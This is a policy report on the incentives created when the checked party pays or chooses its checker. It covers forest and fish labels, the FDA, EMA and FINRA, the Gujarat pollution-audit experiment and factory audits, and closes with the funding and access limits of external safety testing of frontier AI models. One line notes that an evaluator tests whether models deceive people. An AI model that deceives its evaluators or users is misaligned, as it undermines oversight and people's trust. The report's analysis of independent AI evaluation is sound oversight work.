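FSC says it now tests more wood and traces more products back along their supply chains. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that one such check led FSC to block four companies in the birch plywood trade. But tracing a supply chain can take one or two years, according to Peter Feilberg, head of the certification organisation Preferred by Nature, and by then the goods have reached consumers. Earthsight counted ten frauds that FSC had confirmed since 2017 and concluded that outsiders had apparently prompted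 the investigations in nine of them.

FSC collected little more than $1,000 per certificate in 2024, so it can afford to expel almost anyone, and fear of losing one dishonest trader's fee is a poor explanation for this record. It would risk losing far more fees by imposing a control system that burdened all its roughly 68,000 chain-of-custody certificate holders, because many small traders might leave. They can also oppose such a system from inside FSC.

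### How the safeguards have worked

Accreditation is meant to keep certifiers honest. Assurance Services International (ASI) checks certifiers for both schemes and acts on complaints. In 2025, after a complaint, it sent a special team to inspect the Australian work of a certifier with about 4,000 chain-of-custody certificates worldwide, according to ASI's *FSC SCS Assessment Detail*. But FSC owns ASI outright and earns more when certifiers issue more certificates, although ASI has little reason to favour one certifier over another. In June 2026, when a new report criticised companies' reporting and certifiers' audits, FSC (2026) passed the matter to ASI.

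FSC has penalized companies after complaints, but hesitantly. After an investigation of nearly a year, experts recommended that FSC cut ties with Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian company that had routinely bought illegal Romanian timber. FSC's board first chose probation, as Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation* reports, and expelled the company in February 2017 after a further outcry. In 2022 FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese maker of wood pellets, for false claims. Earthsight says the ban should have lasted three and a half years, but FSC lifted it after 14 months. FSC is now revising its complaints procedure and held a second public consultation on it in 2025.

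Public reports have been a better check on fish labels than on wood labels. MSC's certifiers publish detailed assessments, and government scientists measure many of the same stocks. These measurements are independent of the fishing fleets, and Froese and others have used them to challenge MSC. FSC's certifiers publish summaries of forest audits, but there is no comparable public count of the timber moving between companies.

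MSC's trustees decide on its standard, with advice from a technical board and a council of industry, scientists and conservation groups. This means neither fleets nor MSC's critics have a formal veto. A separate board oversees logo licensing and fees, but three of its five members are also trustees, including the trustees' chair. MSC has therefore only partly separated decisions about the standard from decisions about income.

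FSC gives its members more power. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and a motion passes only with a majority in all three. This prevents companies from weakening the standard on their own, but it also lets them block stricter rules. The economic chamber has previously voted down plans for tracking timber volumes.

The chambers faced the conflict between growth and strictness at FSC's General Assembly in Panama in October 2025. Since 2014, FSC had tried to protect most of each intact forest landscape (a large area of forest with little human disturbance) inside certified logging areas. According to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, the issue had stalled FSC's growth for ten years. Zwerts, the biologist behind the study of mammals, proposed replacing fixed limits with conditions meant to keep the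 forest ecologically intact. Earthsight warned that the change, though meant to save these forests, could destroy them. The motion passed, which required majorities of both environmental members and companies. It will probably increase FSC's certified area, but whether it benefits the forests depends on conditions that FSC has yet to write.

Members were more cautious about measures against fraud. The British retailer Kingfisher proposed Motion 30, on a digital system for tracking volumes, and WWF seconded it. Kingfisher sells labelled wood, so it loses if shoppers stop trusting the label. Earlier drafts would have required FSC to adopt the system without another vote. The version that passed commits FSC to evaluating the system and planning further discussion.

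FSC's *Motions Outcomes* also lists a proposal to improve auditors' expertise and oversight, which was not among the 16 motions that passed. ATIBT, a tropical timber association, had backed it, citing poor supervision of subcontractors and audits by people without the right expertise (*Strengthening FSC Auditor Expertise, Oversight and Accountability*). Preferred by Nature has published a call for trials in which companies no longer pay their auditors directly. For now, companies still pay them directly, and FSC's members are not due to vote on making volume tracking compulsory until 2028.

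## Can a public regulator live on fees from the firms it reviews?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) get much of their money from the firms they oversee, but those firms cannot switch to a more lenient regulator the way a sawmill can replace an auditor it dislikes. A company must apply to the FDA to sell a new drug in the United States, and most innovative medicines can reach the European market only through the EMA. American brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces their rules.

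The fees seem to have little effect on individual decisions. Companies gain influence mainly when they help decide how much money the regulator gets and what it must do in return.

| | EMA | FDA drug review | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do firms pay? | 91.5% of the 2026 budget | 77% of costs in 2025 | Nearly all operating revenue |
| Who sets the fees? | EU lawmakers | Congress, on terms the FDA negotiates with industry | FINRA's board, under federal oversight |
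| Does a refused applicant pay? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does approval bring later fees? | Yes, every year | Yes, but a formula fixes the total | Yes, while the firm remains a member |

The percentages come from the European Medicines Agency's *Funding* and the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

### Europe's medicines agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a budget of €615.5 million for 2026. Companies pay it to evaluate new medicines, watch for side effects, inspect factories and give scientific advice. Its scientific committee recommends whether to approve a medicine, and the European Commission makes the formal decision.

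National medicines regulators do most of the assessment. EMA pays them for this work, and they pay their own staff. These payments will come to about €240.4 million in 2026, or 39 per cent of EMA's budget. EMA's committee, not the company, chooses which regulator examines an application, so a national team that recommends refusal does not risk losing the company's next application to a more lenient regulator. Companies have more choice with many generic drugs, because they can ask one national regulator to lead the review and others to accept its assessment.

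A new fee regulation has applied since January 2025. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise* reports that the compromise between governments and the European Parliament requires fees to reflect costs. Citeline's *EMA Fees* reports that a parliamentary committee also wanted transparent estimates of the workload and proper pay for national regulators. The national regulators gained from the change. The European Medicines Agency's *Key Figures in 2025* shows that EMA's revenue rose by 21 per cent that year and its payments to them by 33 per cent. They received more than half of the extra money.

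Many members of EMA's Management Board, which adopts the agency's budget, run the national authorities that EMA pays. They have an interest in higher fees and more work, much like the patent officials on the European Patent Office's council. But a refusal takes about as much work as an approval, so this interest does not favour either outcome. The yearly fees on authorised medicines give EMA some reason to approve them, though it also has to monitor each medicine it approves. Drug companies have no seats on the board.

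### The FDA's fixed total

American taxpayers paid for all drug reviews until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost in 1993 and 75 per cent by 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Fees make up a smaller share of the FDA's total budget, $3.64 billion of $7.07 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). They pay for all of the agency's work on tobacco and about 1 per cent of its work on food.

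In 2025 the FDA charged companies about $4.3 million for a full application for a new drug, whether or not it later approved the drug. Small firms submitting their first application and makers of drugs for rare diseases can be exempt from this fee, and exemptions and waivers covered 43 per cent of that year's applications. The FDA planned to collect four fifths of its fee income from a yearly charge of about $400,000 on each approved product.

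Unlike the American patent office's renewal fees, which reward the office for granting patents, the FDA's annual fees on approved products don't bring it more money when it approves more of them. The law fixes the FDA's total income for the year by a formula, and the FDA then divides most of that total among approved products. If it approved ten more, the fee for each of the roughly 2,800 products now charged would fall by about $1,400 the next year. The formula can raise the total when companies submit more applications, whether or not the FDA approves them.

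FDA reviewers are also freer than patent examiners to reject an application. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, so a reviewer who still has doubts at the deadline can turn the application down.

### Faster reviews

Companies agreed to pay because they wanted quicker decisions. For most new drugs, the FDA now aims to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months of accepting them for review, or six months if the drug has priority. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says that reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and that the median approval now takes 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. About 70 per cent of new medicines once reached patients in other countries first, but now about 70 per cent win their first approval in the United States.

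The Chamber represents companies that benefit from faster approval, and it compares an average with a median, but the change is too large for that to explain. The change also began soon after the fees did. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the median fell to 17 months within two years. The extra money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and tax money would presumably have had the same effect if Congress had been willing to provide it.

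According to the same review, the share of applications the FDA eventually approved rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000. The figures alone can't show whether this happened because the FDA became more lenient or because companies sent in better applications after talking to its staff earlier.

Companies still want more first-round approvals. The Chamber complains that too many drugs the FDA eventually approves fail on the first attempt, often because of problems at the factory.

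### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, published a study of 313 drugs that the FDA had approved from 1993 to 2004. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 97 were approved within two months of the deadline. Of these, 14 per cent, including the painkiller Vioxx, later had severe safety problems, against 3 per cent of the other 216. Vioxx's maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

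The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and kept his conclusion. In the new figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's head of drugs, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

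These percentages represent few drugs, since in the original figures 14 per cent of 97 is about 14 drugs and 3 per cent of 216 is six or seven. If haste caused the whole difference, it led to about 11 extra dangerous approvals in 12 years. Some of the difference may instead come from difficult applications, which may take until the deadline and lead to more unexpected problems later, however carefully the FDA reviews them. A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems.

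A comparison across countries gives a reason to blame deadlines more than fees. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals also surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In their data from the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 per cent of approvals fell in December, more than twice the share that a steady flow would produce. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. Since no industry negotiated a December deadline, the regulators seem to have hurried to meet their own targets, and a tax-funded regulator could do the same.

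Fees still matter because the FDA's formal review deadlines are part of what companies get for paying them. If rushing to meet those deadlines makes reviews worse, companies have helped cause the harm, even though they didn't buy approval for any particular drug.

### A new bargain every five years

The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, its officials negotiate with the industry's trade associations over the fees and over a "commitment letter", which lists the goals the FDA will try to meet. The public can comment, and Congress then has to pass a law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

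If the law lapsed, the FDA would have to dismiss reviewers, and companies would wait longer for decisions. In 2022 a dispute in Congress over drug imports and other amendments delayed the bill. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, had told staff the reserve would last only about five weeks into the new financial year. Lawmakers reached a compromise days before the fees were due to expire, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers strike deal on ‘practically clean’ FDA user fee bill* (2022). An FDA official who wants to keep the staff employed therefore has good reason to bring Congress a deal that the industry supports.

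The latest negotiations began in late 2025. By 9 January 2026, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* listed 57 meetings with industry and three with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders. Much of the agenda was technical, so the number of meetings doesn't measure influence. But companies could discuss draft wording, while the others mostly commented on it.

Drug companies can use talks with the FDA to seek changes in how it monitors drug safety. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and other health data for side effects of drugs already on sale. If Sentinel cannot answer a safety question, the FDA may order the manufacturer to carry out a study, so companies have money at stake in how officials judge the system's limits. In December 2025, negotiators from the trade associations PhRMA and BIO asked for more openness about those judgments, wider access to Sentinel's data and quarterly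 meetings, according to FDA minutes (2025). A week later, the FDA told them that parts of the proposal were not feasible.

The proposed agreement provides for two technical meetings a year with industry. According to FDA minutes (2026), several participants at a consultation in April objected that independent researchers could not attend these meetings and that the agreement had no measures of whether the fees were producing safer drugs for patients. Companies did not get everything they had asked for, and openness about safety judgments may be useful to everyone. But the agreement gives companies a regular discussion of the system that checks their products and offers none to people who might want that system to be stricter.

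Companies also examine how the FDA spends their fees. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that they questioned a rise in payroll spending during a year of staff cuts. That is a fair question, since they pay the fees, but patients have no comparable right to ask why the FDA spent too little on finding side effects.

The government used the negotiations for its own aims. Under the proposal, companies that start human trials in the United States would pay half the application fee, and only American companies could get the small-business waiver. Public Citizen, a consumer group, instead asked the FDA to seek power from Congress to recall dangerous drugs (Public Citizen (2025)).

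The FDA published the proposed letter on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The government must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September that year. BIO, which calls itself a lead industry negotiator, supports the letter (BIO, 2026).

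Some of the Trump administration's health officials had criticised the fees as a threat to public trust (Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*). By November 2025 the administration appeared to have dropped that concern (BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table*, 2025). A senior FDA official expects the recent congressional elections to make little difference to the fees' renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

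### FINRA and its members

FINRA has closer ties to the firms it regulates than the medicines agencies do, because those firms are also its members. It inspects brokers and can fine or expel them. It expects operating revenue of about $1.62 billion in 2026, including roughly $110 million from other regulators that hire it (FINRA (2026)). Most of the rest comes from two charges that are more like levies than fees, one on each firm's revenue and one on trades.

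FINRA loses little income by expelling a broker, because most of the broker's customers will move to other members, which will then owe FINRA more in fees. But FINRA's income rises and falls with the industry's, so a rule that reduced trading would cost it money.

Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, and member firms elect some of the industry representatives. The board approves the budget, fees and rebates. The SEC inspects FINRA, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished. FINRA must also file fee changes with the SEC, which can suspend them.

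In March 2024 FINRA's board approved a series of fee increases. Trading then grew faster than FINRA had expected, and it gave back $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees (Barnes (2026), *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*). Even after these rebates, it had net income of $252.8 million in 2025, mostly from investments (FINRA (2026)). A non-profit body can reasonably return excess fees, but FINRA could also have spent the money on more inspectors, and some of the people who decided came from firms that would receive the rebates.

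FINRA's critics often cite two frauds that came to light around the end of 2008. Bernard Madoff's brokerage had belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he stole billions from his clients. Allen Stanford's brokers, also members, sold fraudulent certificates from his bank in Antigua. FINRA argued that Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business outside its authority. Its defence over Stanford was weaker, because a committee of its board found in 2009 that staff had received several credible warnings and failed to act on them properly. The SEC, whose budget Congress sets, had also received detailed warnings about Madoff and missed the fraud. So dependence on members' money explains FINRA's failures only partly, if at all.

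Some brokers make the opposite complaint, that FINRA is too powerful for a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA's supporters answer that it knows the industry well and that, as FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* stresses, it costs taxpayers nothing. FINRA also publishes a yearly account of how it spends the fines it collects, to avoid the suspicion that it fines brokers to raise money.

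A brokerage firm can leave FINRA by giving up its brokerage business and becoming an investment adviser, regulated by the SEC or a state instead. This limits how far FINRA can raise its charges or tighten its rules without losing some members.

### Who takes part in the bargain

The share of an agency's income that comes from fees is a poor guide to how much influence companies have over it. EMA depends on fees more than the FDA's drug reviewers do, but its fee regulation does not expire, and it does not have to agree on a list of goals with companies to keep its funding. European drug companies can lobby over fees and deadlines as they would over any other law. American companies also get months of scheduled negotiations every five years, and the fee law's expiry date puts pressure on the agency.

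Congress could weaken this influence without giving up the money by making the fees permanent, as it has for the FDA's tobacco work, and setting the agency's goals separately. But Congress would then lose a regular occasion to correct the FDA. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a critique of the FDA's relations with industry, describes the fee laws as one way to realign the agency's priorities while Congress is unwilling to pay the whole cost from taxes. If the five-year cycle stays, patients and independent researchers would need to take part while the FDA and the companies are still drafting the goals.

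## What changes when the firm no longer chooses its auditor?

Most comparisons between ways of paying certifiers are hard to interpret because the certifiers also differ in other respects. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran an experiment instead. They stopped about half of a group of polluting factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and left the arrangements at the rest unchanged. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal pollution reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and Gujarat later adopted only some of them.

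### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, in addition to government inspections. This history comes from 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie is a non-profit that funds evaluations of public policies, including one of this audit policy.

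An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the court had limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

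Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, then about $500. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished because the board was not acting on them, and lost.

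### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued as before.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | A lottery run by the researchers |
| Who paid the auditor? | The plant | A central fund |
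| What was the fee? | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | No | Yes, for a random fifth of readings |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the back-checks unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges could not be hired to audit plants of this class, so they had no business to gain from the plants. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

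The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment tested what happens when plants stop paying their auditors, but not whether plants would willingly pay into a common fund.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect anyone to check them.

### Just below the limit

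The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes the plant without making it look suspiciously clean.

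The colleges also found more plants with very low readings than the auditors had reported. Those plants would have passed with accurate readings, so they had no need for false ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down an ordinary pass than to measure a very good one, so some of the false figures probably came from auditors skipping the work.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5 per cent. Auditors still misreported some results, putting 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

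Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Nearly all of it was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank by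 almost half, although they believed those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up after honest audits were mostly far above it. The board was much more likely to punish these plants, which helps explain why they cut their pollution. When its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for readings above ten times the limit.

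One objection, published on the blog gulzar05 (2015), was that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn this, since some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but the experiment also showed how many reports were false and that plants responded to honest ones, neither of which was obvious beforehand. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though their figures for the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat well.

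### Which change did the work?

Every plant under the new system received the whole package, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also support one another. If a lottery assigns the auditor but the fee covers only half the cost of the tests, the auditor still has a reason to invent readings. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If there are back-checks but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient will attract business.

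When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old one. The bonus probably caused at least part of this increase. But the researchers had also used the first year's back-checks to show auditors how they would be scored, so some auditors may have become more careful because they knew they were being scored, not because of the bonus.

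The other evidence comes from surprise visits, or back-checks, to plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately afterwards, even though their clients still chose and paid them. This suggests that back-checks alone can make reporting somewhat more accurate, though Duflo and colleagues treat the evidence as tentative.

Neither clue shows how much the lottery mattered, since it began at the same time as the higher fee and the back-checks. It may have been essential or less important than the back-checks.

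### Factories that pay but do not choose

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory at different times, so that lasting differences between factories do not distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

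| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor had inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
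| The audit was unannounced | No clear difference |

When the factory paid, auditors reported about 8 per cent fewer violations, a small effect compared with the change in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the factories had less power over the auditors. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories probably paid without choosing the auditor. This would fit other evidence that payment by the party being judged does more harm when that party can also choose who judges it.

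The two results are not directly comparable, though. In Gujarat, a second inspector measured what the auditor should have found. Short and colleagues had only the auditors' own reports, so they could not tell how many violations every auditor had missed.

When the same auditor returned to a factory, the number of reported violations fell by about 4 per cent. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may keep looking at the same things and overlook new ones. Short and colleagues therefore recommend rotating individual auditors. Some managers of auditing companies told them that sending the same auditor back saved time, because they already knew the factory.

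An independent auditor also has to be competent. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Yet the managers interviewed for the study chose teams mostly by who was available and spoke the right language.

### Who pays the overseer of company auditors?

Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay their own auditors. After the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board, a private non-profit body, decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them.

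The Act pays for the board through a compulsory charge on listed companies, based on their market value, and the SEC approves the board's budget. A company cannot avoid the charge by choosing another overseer, so a company that is unhappy with an inspection cannot punish the board financially. Companies and accounting firms can still lobby the SEC for a smaller budget.

In the United States, the board's inspections are a form of back-check with independent funding. The accounting firm that does the first inspection has no such funding and still loses income if a client replaces it. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it.

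A yearly lottery would be harder to run for company accounts than for pollution. The auditor of a multinational bank may need a long time to learn how its books work, and would have to start again with a new client each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. Longer assignments would save work but give the auditor and the client more time to become close.

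### What made the experiment workable

About nine in ten of the Gujarat plants that filed audits were textile factories, and 42 audit firms worked in the area in the first year. Almost any firm could audit almost any plant, so a lottery was practical. In an industry with four companies and two qualified auditors, a lottery would repeatedly assign each auditor the same clients. The four companies could also together pressure whoever ran the lottery to remove the stricter auditor from the list.

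Back-checks were useful because two competent people measuring the same chimney should usually get similar results. But emissions change from day to day, so one mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. The researchers therefore averaged each auditor's errors over several pollutants. That is harder when an auditor does only two audits a year, or has to judge something on which a second auditor could honestly disagree, such as whether a company's safety procedures are adequate.

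Gujarat also had a separate group of qualified inspectors, the engineering colleges, to check the auditors. In a small field, the only people able to repeat an audit may be the auditor's competitors or former colleagues. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

The state could also force plants to take part. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the plants. Even so, about 30 per cent of plants under each system filed no audit in a given year, and some of the dirtiest may have been among them. A voluntary scheme such as a forest label has less power over companies, because a company assigned a strict auditor can give up the label.

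Somebody must also set the fee. The American plan to assign credit rating agencies, which was never adopted, had the same problem. A lottery therefore moves much of the responsibility for good audits from the market to the authority that runs the lottery, which may be one reason such schemes are rare.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed audit fee paid by plants, and back-checks. The High Court had created the audits, so it also had to approve the changes, which took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so officials cannot influence who audits a plant. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020).

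J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found in 2019 that officials were only reviewing the reports, and that nobody was doing back-checks, which involve returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said Gujarat's pollution control board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

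A later review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), gives some reason for concern. CAG examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for the two years to March 2019. Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says the auditors' figures did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. The board had not questioned auditors about missing data, and the public could not see the reports.

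The mismatches could have been honest errors rather than lies by the auditors. The units were also power stations, refineries and other industrial sites, unlike most plants in the experiment. But without regular back-checks, the board cannot know how honest its randomly assigned auditors are. It also had little capacity to find out. According to CAG, the number of permits the board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2019–20, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter.

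Other states have found the reform harder to copy. An order by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted moderately polluting plants from routine inspection if they submitted a report from an auditor the board had picked at random, whereas Gujarat's audits supplemented government inspections. 3ie reports that by 2019 neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the idea, had changed its system in practice. Neither state had Gujarat's court order or its existing supply of auditors.

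In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits that require random assignment of auditors to projects but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's tasks, which could let companies choose their auditors again. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled payment, rotation and strong penalties for false reports.

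Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for not requiring publication of audit reports and for letting a government official's findings override an auditor's. The override could be useful, since an official who visits the same plant can check whether the auditor told the truth. But this requires enough officials to make the visits, and Policy Circle reports that nearly one in five posts at India's central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025.

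## Who pays for checks on frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, still largely decide who checks their work. As of December 2026, donors and governments pay for much of the outside testing and developers pay for some of it, but hardly anyone can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. The main American bills and pledges would make checks more regular, but most would also let each developer choose and pay its own checker, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

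### Money and access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety tests of frontier models, mostly at a handful of non-profit organisations and government institutes. METR, a non-profit, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another non-profit, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, has 15 to 20. Such non-profits generally rely on a mixture of donations and payments from developers.

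Governments pay for some larger teams. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Some developers also hire conventional security auditors to test their defences against hackers.

Even donations can come from people with a stake in the result. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists foundations, current and former employees of frontier developers, and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, among AVERI's funders. An insurer of AI risks would gain from more audits, though lenient audits would be of little use to it.

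An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The contract often also limits what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to the next model. For an evaluator paid by donors, losing access is much like losing a client, because the evaluator would have little work left for donors to fund.

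The European Union comes closest to requiring outside checks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers that sign it to independent external evaluations, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. At the start of 2026 many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Since developers have to find the evaluators, they will normally also choose and pay them. The Act separately lets the European Commission examine a model itself, in which case the Commission chooses and pays the examiners.

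### The American plans of 2026

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that brokers pay for and the SEC supervises. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes the plan. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Most board members would be independent. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power.

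The idea already had support. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed such a body in April and that Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one, with the SEC as supervisor. In August, however, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that a draft order to create the body had made no further progress.

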